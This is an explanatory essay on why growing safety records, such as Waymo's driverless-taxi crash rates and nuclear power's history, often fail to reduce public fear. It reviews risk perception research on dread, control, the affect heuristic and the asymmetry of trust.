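# Why a growing safety record rarely reduces public fear

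## What a safety record is and what polls of fear measure

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, calculates that through June 2026 its driverless taxis had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Yet the share of Americans who think the roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025, according to two Gallup polls that James compares in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*.

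Americans may have begun to warm to self-driving cars since then, according to *More Americans are open to robotaxi, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026). But the pattern is older than driverless cars, since many people have also kept fearing nuclear power, some food technologies and flying through years of safe use. Psychologists have studied the reasons since the 1970s, in a field now known as risk perception research. Whether the public is mistaken depends on what a safety record contains and on what people meant when they answered the pollster.

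### What counts as a safety record

A safety record is the number of harmful events, which may be zero, over a known amount of use (miles driven, flights flown, tasks done, people served). Dividing the number of events by the amount of use, called the denominator, gives the incident rate, for example injury crashes per million miles.

The number of crashes can rise while the crash rate falls. Suppose a robotaxi firm has 4 injury crashes over 2 million miles in its first year and 9 over 9 million miles in its second. The number of crashes has more than doubled, but the rate has halved from 2 per million miles to 1. A resident who follows the local news will have read nine crash stories, up from four the year before, and none about the 7 million additional miles. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, quote the writer Richard Bach on a couple he took up for their first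 flight. The couple knew aeroplanes from headlines about collisions and had never read a report of a small plane taking off and landing safely.

The choice of denominator also affects how large a risk seems. In the figures that Slovic and colleagues used, a fatal car accident happened about once in 3.5 million trips, which makes a seat belt seem hardly worth the trouble. Over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chances are roughly 1 in 100 of dying in a crash and 1 in 3 of suffering at least one disabling injury. In a small pilot study, people asked to consider the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favorably than people who considered the risk per trip.

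A rate shows whether a technology is safe enough, or safer than what it replaces, only when compared with a baseline. Waymo builds its baseline for human drivers from police crash records and mileage data for the cities where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Crash reporting also differs. A driverless operator must tell the federal regulator about any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury, whereas a human driver's crash enters the data only if the police file a report. The regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

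That correction is large. Suppose police files for the invented firm's city record 2 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. The firm, at 1 per million, looks twice as safe. Correcting for the missing 32% raises the human rate to about 2.9, which makes the firm look almost three times as safe. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes in general but not for serious ones, for which it has no estimate of under-reporting. It also publishes the identifiers of its crash reports so that other researchers can redo the comparison. Sceptics can still question the comparison because, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out, the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

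Waymo lists no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance at the local benchmark rate, so the zero is encouraging but could be partly luck. Zero crashes over 80 million miles would be much stronger evidence of safety. A company that says its product has never hurt anyone, without saying how much it has been used, has not given a safety record in this sense.

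### What the polls ask

A headline about public fear may be based on how likely people think harm is, how they feel, whether they trust those in charge, or whether they consent.

Perceived risk is how risky people judge something to be, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. *Rating the Risks* (1979), by the same group as *Facts vs. Fears*, asked people to rank thirty activities and technologies by riskiness, give the least risky a 10, and score the others in proportion, so that a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Pollsters ask simpler questions, as when Gallup asked which mix of human-driven and driverless cars would make the roads safest. Of the four, the estimated chance of harm is the one a safety record bears on most directly, since anyone who learns the crash rate and believes it has a reason to change their answer.

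Even so, the estimate depends on how the question is asked. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated how deadly influenza is. Those who estimated the death rate directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch the disease in a normal year and then estimated the number of deaths, and their average works out at 6 per 100,000. The form of the question changed the estimated risk by a factor of more than sixty, which is a good reason not to read much into a poll figure without knowing the wording, and not to compare polls that used different wordings.

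A person can feel fear without thinking harm is likely. A nervous flyer may know the accident statistics and still be afraid. The motoring organisation AAA surveys Americans on whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, would trust it, or are unsure. AAA's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern* reports that in 2025 six in ten were afraid and 13% would trust the technology. Someone who believes the car drives better than she does, but would still be frightened riding in it, has to pick one answer, and neither "afraid" nor "would trust it" describes her accurately.

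Questions about comfort also pick up concerns unrelated to crashes. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" and 71% answered not too comfortable or not at all. Some of them presumably expected a crash. But *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a survey of 8,567 adults from the same winter in which about a quarter said they would be comfortable riding alone in such a car and only a sixth said so of sharing one with strangers. The car is the same in both cases, so part of the discomfort is about the other passengers, and a lower crash rate would not reduce it.

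Trust in those in charge is trust in people and institutions rather than machines, but surveys don't always use the word that way. The questionnaire behind the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) had an item on how much drivers would trust an automated vehicle to avoid a crash, which measures how likely they think a crash is. A question about trust in those in charge would be something like "How confident are you that the companies running these cars, and the agencies overseeing them, would tell the public about a serious fault?" Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed, distinguishes trust in the people who inform the public, the company that creates the exposure, the agency meant to protect people, and the process by which someone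 decided to expose them. A company can't easily win trust by publishing its own safety record, because readers must already trust it somewhat to take the figures at face value. They need less trust in the company to believe crash reports that the law requires and outsiders can check.

Acceptability is whether people consent to a risk, which can differ from how likely they think harm is. A poll might measure it by asking, "Should companies be allowed to run driverless cars in your town, and on what conditions?" People attach conditions to their consent and bring in other concerns, so a good safety record does not secure it in the way it would if there were a level of risk below which a technology could operate without further worry. Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* describes the hope for such a level, which lies behind much risk management. In a survey reported in Ardary's *Poll* (2026), Texans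 favoured self-driving vehicles in principle but wanted stricter safety rules and wanted operators to answer for what their cars do. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) found that the leading worry about driverless cars in Britain is lost jobs, which a crash record does not address.

Researchers can also measure consent separately from perceived risk. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged how risky each of thirty activities and technologies was, how risky it could acceptably be, and how much benefit it brought. They generally thought current risks were too high, and their ratings of current risk showed little systematic relationship to their ratings of benefit.

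Batur and Pendyala's survey provides the best current evidence that a group can trust a technology far more than others do and still want just as much oversight. People who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transport as more reliable. They were no less likely to want a way to take manual control, or to want communities to have a say in how such systems operate. Because riders choose to ride, the survey cannot show that riding made them more trusting.

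Separating the measures also limits what one can call an error. Calibration is the match between how much people fear or trust something and what the evidence supports. The idea comes from studies of confidence. Slovic and colleagues had people pick the more common of two causes of death and state the odds that they were right. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, when good calibration would have meant 99%. A person's estimate of crash risk can likewise be too high or too low. It is harder to say how a refusal of consent could be miscalibrated if the refusal is about jobs or about who decides.

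### The nuclear dispute of the 1970s

Researchers began to draw these distinctions because of a dispute over nuclear power that engineers thought they should have won. By the late 1970s, even before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, opponents had delayed the licensing and construction of plants in the United States and caused political turmoil in several European countries. The industry's defenders pointed to how few deaths they expected. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US government published in 1975, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against an accident that size at about 2 million to 1 in a given year with a hundred reactors running. *Rating the Risks* reported that when lay people were asked to imagine a disastrous year for nuclear power, more than a quarter gave answers that implied 100,000 deaths or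 more.

Other writers compared the risks of different hazards. One table listed activities that each add one chance in a million of dying within a year. Two analysts ranked hazards by how much they shorten life expectancy and proposed that society's priorities should roughly follow the ranking. They noted that radiation received a great deal of attention despite ranking near the bottom. Some experts concluded that the public needed to be educated about the real risks, but the public did not come to share their view.

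Slovic and colleagues thought the educators had misread the problem. They argued that comparing risks doesn't tell people what to decide. People can't easily act on the information that an hour on a motorcycle is as risky as an hour of being 75 years old. The risk estimates were also less certain than the engineers implied. Serious reactor accidents were too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them, so they used fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail with a probability attached to each branch. Engineers had to judge which branches to include. Official reviewers were certain in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study had understated the uncertainty of its estimates. The public also remembered that experts had been wrong about radiation before, when doctors irradiated enlarged tonsils and officials let people watch atomic tests at close range.

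The disagreement continued after that decade. According to *The perception gap* (2012), most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but rate medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, as more risky.

### Four explanations

Researchers have since offered four explanations for this persistence. One is that fear responds to qualities of a hazard, such as dread and lack of control, or to an overall good or bad feeling about it (the affect heuristic), and only weakly to death rates. A second is that people discount good news, and that which figures they believe depends on trust. A third is that a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, so continued worry may be reasonable. The fourth is that fear falls once people have lived with a technology for a while.

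All four explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If distrust is the obstacle, people who accept a safety record as accurate should be calmer than everyone else. If dread is the obstacle, those people should be nearly as afraid as before. The argument from rare disasters implies that reassurance should grow with the amount of use the record covers, quickly for car crashes, which are common enough to count, and very slowly for reactor meltdowns. If familiarity reduces fear, people who use a technology or live beside it should become less afraid even when nobody shows them a figure.

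The explanations also differ on whether fearful people are mistaken. According to the argument from rare disasters, they have read the evidence correctly. If they discount good news, they are not using evidence they have, though someone with grounds to distrust its source may be right not to use it. If dread drives their fear, they may have no mistaken belief about death rates, because they were not judging death rates.

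## The view that fear follows dread and lack of control, not death rates

The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that lay people mean much more than the number of deaths each year when they call a technology risky. If people meant only deaths, their ratings should follow the death statistics, and a technology that stops killing people should in time stop frightening them. In the psychologists' method, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many scales and the researchers look for the few factors behind the ratings.

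### Risk ratings and annual deaths

The thirty activities and technologies ranged from bicycles and home appliances to handguns, surgery, commercial aviation and nuclear power. *Rating the Risks* compared ratings from students, experts, and members of the League of Women Voters and the Active Club. All three lay groups thought motorcycles, cars and handguns highly risky, and vaccinations and power mowers fairly safe. League members and students ranked nuclear power riskiest, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts thought nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, but thought electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier.

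The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the thirty hazards. Some were counts of known victims, as for handguns and airliners, and others were uncertain inferences, as for nuclear power. The experts' average ratings correlated with the death estimates at 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the ratings that goes with deaths, which is about 85% for the experts and between 25% and 38% for the lay groups. Lay people took some account of deaths, but deaths were a minor part of what they were rating.

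These deaths were yearly totals for the whole country, not rates per hour or per trip. A dangerous activity can have a low total because few people do it, which is probably why the experts rated mountain climbing much less risky than lay people did. For mountain climbing, the lay ratings may have been closer to the rate per hour or per trip than the experts' ratings were.

The team first considered whether the potential for catastrophe explained the difference. They asked people to estimate deaths in an average year, and then how many times higher the number would be in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, the answers implied enormous death tolls, which the researchers thought explained much or all of the gap between its rating and its death count. But disasters matter little for most of the thirty hazards, so they could explain only part of the ratings overall.

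Experts and the public also disagree outside these questionnaires. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 exercise in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In polls from around the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution.

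### Nine qualities and two factors

To find what else went into the ratings, the researchers had people score each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?*, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could. In their version, people rated whether the risk is taken voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well science knows it, and whether a person can avoid harm through skill or diligence. They also rated whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it "reasonably calmly" or dread it at gut level, and how likely a mishap is to kill.

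Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. Raters saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, and ordinary electric power as more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreaded than nuclear power. This suggests that people did not dislike radiation or electricity as such. According to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, when the team extended the work to some 90 hazards, raters thought dynamite was deadly but fairly controllable, and cars raised few of the concerns that nuclear power did, even though they kill far more people.

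Many of the nine scales overlap. When people thought a hazard was voluntary, for instance, they usually also thought it was well known and controllable. Factor analysis replaces overlapping scales with a smaller number of independent factors. It uses the correlations among the nine scales across the thirty hazards to find which scales rise and fall together. Each scale has a loading on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the two are related.

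In *How safe is safe enough?*, two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the nine ratings. The researchers called them technological risk and severity, but later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), calls them unknown risk and dread risk. The researchers plotted all thirty hazards by their scores on the two factors, and nuclear power lay far out on both axes.

The loadings below, from Fox-Glassman and Weber, cover the 1978 study and their 2013 repeat of it. A positive loading always indicates the quality named in the first column.

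| Quality | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
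| Dreaded at gut level | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal if a mishap happens | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Of the nine qualities, only dread and the likelihood that a mishap is fatal correlated clearly with perceived risk in 1978, with correlations of about two-thirds each. Using those two qualities and people's own estimates of deaths in ordinary and disastrous years, the team could predict the League's and students' risk ratings almost perfectly, with a multiple correlation of 0.95. The experts' ratings were not related to any of the nine. Lay people and experts had, in effect, meant different things by "risk". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) argued in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that lay people had a richer idea of risk than the experts.

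### The same study 35 years later

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Thirty-three rated the risks of the thirty hazards, the other 42 rated the benefits, and everyone rated the nine qualities. The ranking by risk had hardly changed since 1978, with a correlation of 0.83. Handguns scored 77 for risk, nuclear power 64 and smoking 56, compared with 20 for vaccinations and X-rays.

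The stable ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Smoking and handguns killed many people in both periods, so the order should have held fairly well even if people had been rating deaths alone. The ratings also cannot show a general change in fear. Raters score every hazard relative to the least risky one, so their ratings would stay the same if they came to fear all thirty half as much.

Other answers did change, with the share of judgments that found the current level of risk acceptable rising from 40% in 1978 to 66% in 2013 and the share that wanted more safety falling from 50% to 26%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that many of the hazards had become safer. The samples also differed, and the original researchers described the 1978 raters, who were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, as liberal and environmentally minded.

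Raters in 2013 judged the thirty hazards to be older, better known and more controllable than raters did in 1978, but average dread barely changed, from 2.85 out of 7 to 2.84. This fits the view that dread does not respond to safety records, though dread rose for some hazards and fell for others. Flying became much safer, and no hazard fell further on the dread factor, but flying still ranked second. Vaccines also became safer, yet they rose on both the dread and unknown-risk factors. Nuclear power fell from an extreme position on unknown risk to tenth of the thirty, but people still dreaded it more than anything else on the list. These comparisons are rough because neither study had enough people for a statistical test of the change.

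### Judging risk from a feeling

Slovic's later work suggested that such qualities might affect a judgment about the chance of dying because a feeling comes before the judgment. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as the goodness or badness that a person feels, consciously or not, and attaches to a thing. People who use the affect heuristic judge both the risk and the benefit of a technology from that one feeling instead of working out each.

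The idea grew out of the finding that people often rate activities with high benefits as low in risk. In reality, very risky activities tend to bring large benefits, because society usually prohibits things that are both dangerous and useless. Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994 that people's ratings depended on whether they liked the activity. Those who liked it judged its risks low and its benefits high, and those who disliked it did the opposite.

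People could produce the same pattern without any feeling if they subtracted risk from benefit and reported the difference, whether the researcher asked about risk or benefit. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, thought people did something like this, because hazards that brought pleasure or economic gain received lower risk ratings. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to separate the two explanations by putting people under time pressure. Because subtraction takes time, the pressure should strengthen the link between risk and benefit if people rely on feeling, but not if they calculate.

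Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items. Twenty-eight students had about five seconds for each rating, and 26 had no time limit. For each item, the researchers correlated the risk and benefit ratings across the students in each group. The average correlation was −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the unhurried group. For nuclear power the figures were −0.30 and −0.07, and for alcoholic drinks −0.71 and 0.07. When the researchers calculated a correlation for each student instead, the gap was smaller, −0.45 against −0.33, and fell just short of statistical significance even on a one-sided test. With so few students, this is only suggestive evidence that feeling plays a role in these judgments.

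Their other experiment bears more directly on safety records. About 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a paragraph about each, and rated them again. The paragraphs described high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit, and each student read only one kind. The low-risk paragraph on nuclear power described its good safety record, an accident rate comparable with that of other electricity industries, and federal regulators on site at every plant. After reading it, students rated the risk of nuclear power at 6.61 on average, down from 7.48. They also rated its benefits at 6.02, up from 5.25, although they had read nothing about benefits.

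The affect heuristic predicts the rise in judged benefit. The fall in judged risk is evidence against the claim that a safety record has no effect. But the fall was modest, the researchers measured it straight after the students had read the paragraph, and the mention of regulators may have caused part of it. Ratings of nuclear power were also the hardest to change among the three technologies. Across the four paragraphs about nuclear power, 45% of students changed the targeted rating in the intended direction, 34% did not change it, and 21% changed it in the opposite direction.

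Some studies don't find that people link high benefit with low risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no correlation between average ratings of risk and benefit across their thirty hazards, and the 1978 team found none either. In the 2013 study, the instructions told people who rated benefits to ignore the risks and to think about jobs, money and enjoyment. This may have kept people's general liking or dislike of a hazard from influencing their ratings as much as it did in the Oregon experiment.

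Strong feeling may also make people less sensitive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) found that people preferred a prize that arouses little feeling to one that arouses a lot when they were certain to get their choice, but the reverse when they had only a small chance of getting it.

Standard theories of choice do not easily explain that reversal. Suppose a person values the unemotional prize at *u* and the emotional one at *e*, and gives a chance *p* the weight *w(p)*. She compares *w(p)* × *u* with *w(p)* × *e*. If *u* is larger than *e*, she prefers the unemotional prize at every *p*, because the weight is the same on both sides. Her preference can reverse only if the weight depends on the prize. Rottenstreich and Hsee propose that when the outcome is emotional, people react strongly to the step from impossible to possible, and less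 to differences between middling probabilities.

If death in a crash is an outcome of that kind, halving the risk from two in a million trips to one in a million may do little to reassure a frightened passenger, because a crash is still possible. Physical reactions seem to follow a similar pattern. Elliott reported in 1975 that people waiting for an electric shock had the same heart rate whether the chance of a shock was 50% or 100%. However, these findings come from laboratory choices and shocks, and no participant had years of safe experience to draw on.

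### Control

Control, unlike dread, concerns the situation of the person at risk. The 2013 raters judged how far someone exposed to a hazard can avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence", on a scale from 1 (uncontrollable) to 7 (controllable). Nuclear power scored 2.19, commercial aviation 2.68 and surgery 2.71. Motor vehicles scored 4.41, bicycles 5.42 and swimming 5.56.

A safety record cannot change how much control passengers believe they have. Someone in the back of an airliner or a driverless taxi can do almost nothing to prevent a crash, whether the fleet crashes once in a million miles or once in a billion. Gregory and Mendelsohn left control out of their analysis because they were looking for things that the managers of a hazard could change, and people's beliefs about control depend mostly on the kind of hazard. A company can change those beliefs only by changing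 the product, for example by giving riders a way to take over. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, people who had ridden in driverless cars wanted that option no less than other respondents did.

Control also affects how well an average crash rate describes one person's risk. The rate for human drivers includes drunk and reckless drivers as well as sober and careful ones. A driver who thinks she is careful expects to do better than that average, and she may be right. In a driverless car, her risk is the fleet's rate, however careful she is. This is one reason someone might reasonably want a driverless car to be much safer than the average driver.

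There is less evidence that lack of control makes a hazard seem riskier. In 1978, control ratings had almost no correlation with perceived risk (−0.04). In 2013, after Fox-Glassman and Weber adjusted for the other eight qualities, people rated more controllable hazards as riskier, by 14.7 points for each step on the control scale. Smoking probably helps explain this, since people think smokers can avoid the harm but know that many do not.

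Across the thirty hazards in 2013, people dreaded a hazard more when they thought it less controllable, with a correlation of 0.70. Control had loaded mainly on the unknown factor in 1978, but in 2013 it loaded mainly on the dread factor. *Perception of risk* had already grouped lack of control with dread by 1987, so the change cannot be due only to the passage of 35 years. It may have more to do with which hazards, scales and people the researchers chose.

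### Where the incident rate would have to enter

None of the scales people used to rate risks measures how often accidents happen. Whether a risk is voluntary or controllable depends on the position of the person exposed, and whether it is delayed or catastrophic depends on the form the harm takes. The fatality scale measures how deadly an accident is once it has happened, so a company that halves its number of crashes does not change its score. Newness wears off with time, whether or not accidents happen. A technology could therefore go from ten accidents a year to one and keep the same score on every scale.

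The two knowledge scales are an exception, since people can learn something about the risk from a published record. But in 2013 the hazards that people thought were better known to those exposed received higher risk ratings, perhaps because knowing more about a hazard can mean knowing how dangerous it is.

That argument rests on the wording of the questions. Gregory and Mendelsohn came closer to a test. They reanalysed ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities, which Slovic's team had collected from 175 people at the end of the 1970s, to see which characteristics predicted dread and which predicted perceived risk. One characteristic was the number of deaths people expected in an average year. They compared the characteristics on a common scale, on which 0 means no relationship once the others are held constant.

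The strength of the relationship between expected deaths and dread was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For perceived risk it was 0.37, and only the threat to future generations mattered more. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that reducing deaths might do little to reduce dread or win public support for a technology. The dread result is somewhat fragile. When they reduced the seven-point scales to three levels, the figure for dread rose to 0.23 and became statistically significant, and the figure for perceived risk rose to 0.62. They also measured the deaths people expected, so a safety record that people have not heard of or do not believe would not affect the measure.

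The view that fear does not depend on the safety record is therefore better supported for dread than for perceived risk. In the 2013 ratings, people gave commercial aviation a risk score of 34 and motor vehicles 50, so they knew that cars are more dangerous. But they dreaded flying far more, at 4.49 against 2.56 for driving. More statistics would do little to reduce the fear of someone who already accepts that flying is safer.

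All of this evidence compares different hazards at one time, or different people at two times, so it does not show how the same people's dread changes as a technology's safety record grows. Dread does not vary with deaths from one hazard to another. This is a reason to expect that it would not fall as a single hazard becomes safer, but it is not proof. Slovic argued that people may also take an accident as a signal of worse to come, in which case a safety record could affect fear when an accident breaks it.

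### Whether dread is an emotion

The dread factor combines a scale about gut feeling with scales about how many people a hazard kills at once and how often a mishap is fatal, so it covers more than the fear its name suggests. In 1978 the fatality scale had the highest loading, 0.91, compared with 0.60 for gut feeling. In *Judging dread*, a doctoral thesis with 1,838 respondents from 28 countries, Griffiths (2015) tested whether the factor measures emotion by giving people either emotionally or neutrally worded questionnaires. If dread were a feeling, emotional wording should have changed the dread ratings generally.

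The emotional wording mostly affected how people judged personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change their estimates of how severe the consequences would be, which influenced their judgments much more. Griffiths concluded that the dread factor is mainly an unemotional measure of severity, and that the emotion in it is separate and connected with control and choice.

If he is right, the explanation survives in a different form. The incident rate does not include severity, just as it does not include gut feeling, so a better rate would still leave severity unchanged. The affect experiments do not depend on the dread scale either, because Finucane and colleagues asked only about risk and benefit. But a person who fears nuclear power because a meltdown would be terrible holds a belief about accidents, so it would be a mistake to call that person emotional. Evidence about how bad the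 worst accident could be might change that belief, even if a count of safe years does not.

### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg raised a different objection, that the factors explain little of the variation between individuals. The strong correlations come from averages. The researchers averaged everyone's dread of each hazard, such as nuclear power or bicycles, and then compared the thirty averages.

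Suppose three people rate nuclear power 5, 6 and 7 for dread, and 65, 80 and 65 for risk. They rate bicycles 1, 2 and 3 for dread, and 22, 16 and 22 for risk. Nuclear power averages 6 for dread and 70 for risk, while bicycles average 2 and 20, so the more dreaded hazard is also rated much riskier. But for each hazard, the three people's dread ratings are uncorrelated with their risk ratings.

Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averaging loses detail and probably makes individuals look more consistent than they are. Participants also disagreed with one another a good deal. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, they scored 0.28 for dread and 0.24 for control, the lowest of the nine characteristics.

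Averages are still the right evidence for some questions, such as why the public as a whole fears nuclear power more than X-rays. That question is about a difference between hazards, and the factors describe that difference well. Sjöberg's objection matters more for predicting which people a safety record will reassure. That requires knowing why the same reactor frightens some people and not others.

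Gregory and Mendelsohn point out that they could not test trust, blame or outrage, because the original psychometric questionnaires did not measure them. Trust, at least, could plausibly affect fear. Two people may agree that a reactor accident would be catastrophic and beyond their control, but differ in how much they fear the plant near their town because one believes the operator and the other does not.

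## The view that good news is discounted and trust decides what is believed

Most people cannot check a reactor's accident figures, so they have to decide whether to believe the people who publish them. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that bad events lower trust more than good events raise it, a claim researchers call trust asymmetry. If he is right, a company that gains a little trust with each accident-free year can lose all of it in a week. Slovic saw public conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that destroy trust, rather than as a result of ignorance or irrationality.

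### Forty-five news items about a nuclear plant

Slovic's evidence came from 103 college students, who imagined a large nuclear plant in their community and considered 45 short news items about its management. Some items were good news, such as a year with no reported safety problems, careful selection and training of staff, or managers who lived near the plant. Others were bad news, such as officials covering up a safety problem or delaying inspections to meet a monthly electricity quota. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the management, then rated the strength of the effect from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful).

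Bad news received the strongest ratings far more often than good news did. The best comparison is between two items that differ only in direction. Half of the students gave a 6 or 7 to a report by the county medical examiner that people living near the plant were in worse health than the regional average, but only 18% did so for a report that they were in better health.

Only one piece of good news had much effect. It described a board of local citizens and environmentalists that monitored the plant and had the legal authority to close it if its members came to think the plant unsafe. The students learned nothing from it about how safe the plant had been.

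Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. Bad events, such as an accident or a lie, are usually visible and specific, so a reporter can write about them. Good events are often just the absence of trouble, and Slovic asked how many of them a single day of safe operation counts as. He also thought that people believe sources of bad news more readily than sources of good news, and that distrust sustains itself. People who distrust a plant's managers avoid them, so they miss experiences that might change their minds, and they interpret whatever they do hear in light of their distrust.

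Even an unbiased person can reasonably react more strongly to bad news than to good news. Suppose half of all plants are well run and half are badly run, and that in any year the public learns of a cover-up at 1% of the well-run plants and 20% of the badly run ones. A neighbour who hears of a cover-up should put the chance that her plant is badly run at about 95%. A year without one is common at both kinds of plant, so it should raise her confidence that the plant is well run only from 50% to about 55%. About fourteen such years would cancel out one cover-up. She can give good news its full weight and still react less to it, because a quiet year is weaker evidence about the managers than a scandal is.

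The students' ratings cannot show how much trust a long safety record would earn. Respondents rated each event as though it were the only one, according to the description of the data, which Slovic later archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). Fourteen quiet years together might earn considerable trust even if one year earns little. The students were also predicting how they would react to news about an imaginary plant.

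### Findings of danger and findings of safety

Most of Slovic's items were about how managers behaved. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative than Positive?*, looked at scientific results, which are closer to what a company publishes when it reports a safety record. In the first of their three studies, people trusted research that indicated a health risk more than research that indicated little risk, regardless of the source's credibility. In the second, people's confidence in the results rose with the size of the risk indicated. In the third, people had more confidence in animal tests suggesting that a food additive harms humans than in those suggesting that it is harmless.

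The first study matters most for companies, because organisations that people distrust are usually advised to let someone more credible present their figures. A credible source may well be more persuasive in general. But if people doubt findings of safety more than findings of danger by the same margin whoever reports them, a university still faces more doubt when it announces good news than when it announces bad news.

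Some of that doubt is reasonable. A small animal test can easily miss a rare harm, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a positive one. A large effect is also less likely than a small one to be a fluke, so people have good reason to be more confident in it. Siegrist and Cvetkovich concluded that the asymmetry may help explain why people fear so many of the hazards of modern life, and that conclusion doesn't depend on people being irrational.

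### Prior attitudes

A rival explanation is that people trust news, good or bad, that fits what they already think. If most people in a sample dislike nuclear power, the average response to bad news about a reactor will be stronger than the average response to good news, even if no one gives bad news extra weight. Slovic's students and Siegrist and Cvetkovich's participants may have been suspicious of reactors and food additives to begin with. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare people who started with different attitudes instead of averaging over the whole sample.

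In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) ran two surveys, one about the nuclear power industry and one about the food supply industry. Both the type of news and people's initial trust in the industry affected how much they trusted it afterwards. People who initially distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news.

That result alone does not show that distrustful people filter the news, because someone who starts with little trust will usually end with less than a trusting neighbour even if both give the news the same weight. The nuclear survey provides better evidence, because the researchers also asked how positive and how informative each item was. People with low trust rated both good and bad news as less positive than people with high trust did. They also found bad news more informative than good news, and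 more informative than trusting people found it. If people had judged informativeness by surprise, the trusting group should have found bad news more informative, since they had less reason to expect it. The distrustful group seems instead to have treated bad news as a sign of what the industry is really like.

White and colleagues studied the same question in *Trust in Risky Messages* (2003) and found that people's existing attitudes affected which messages they trusted. The clearest test came a year later in Britain, where most people opposed genetically modified (GM) food. For *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed 396 people and found, as Slovic had, that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. They then divided the respondents by their attitude to GM food to test the two explanations.

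| | Opponents of GM food | People with intermediate attitudes | Supporters of GM food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if bad news weighs more for everyone | Bad news counts more | Bad news counts more | Bad news counts more |
| Expected if people only confirm prior attitudes | Bad news counts more | Neither counts more | Good news counts more |
| What Poortinga and Pidgeon found | Interpreted events in line with their opposition | Bad news counted more | Interpreted events in line with their support |

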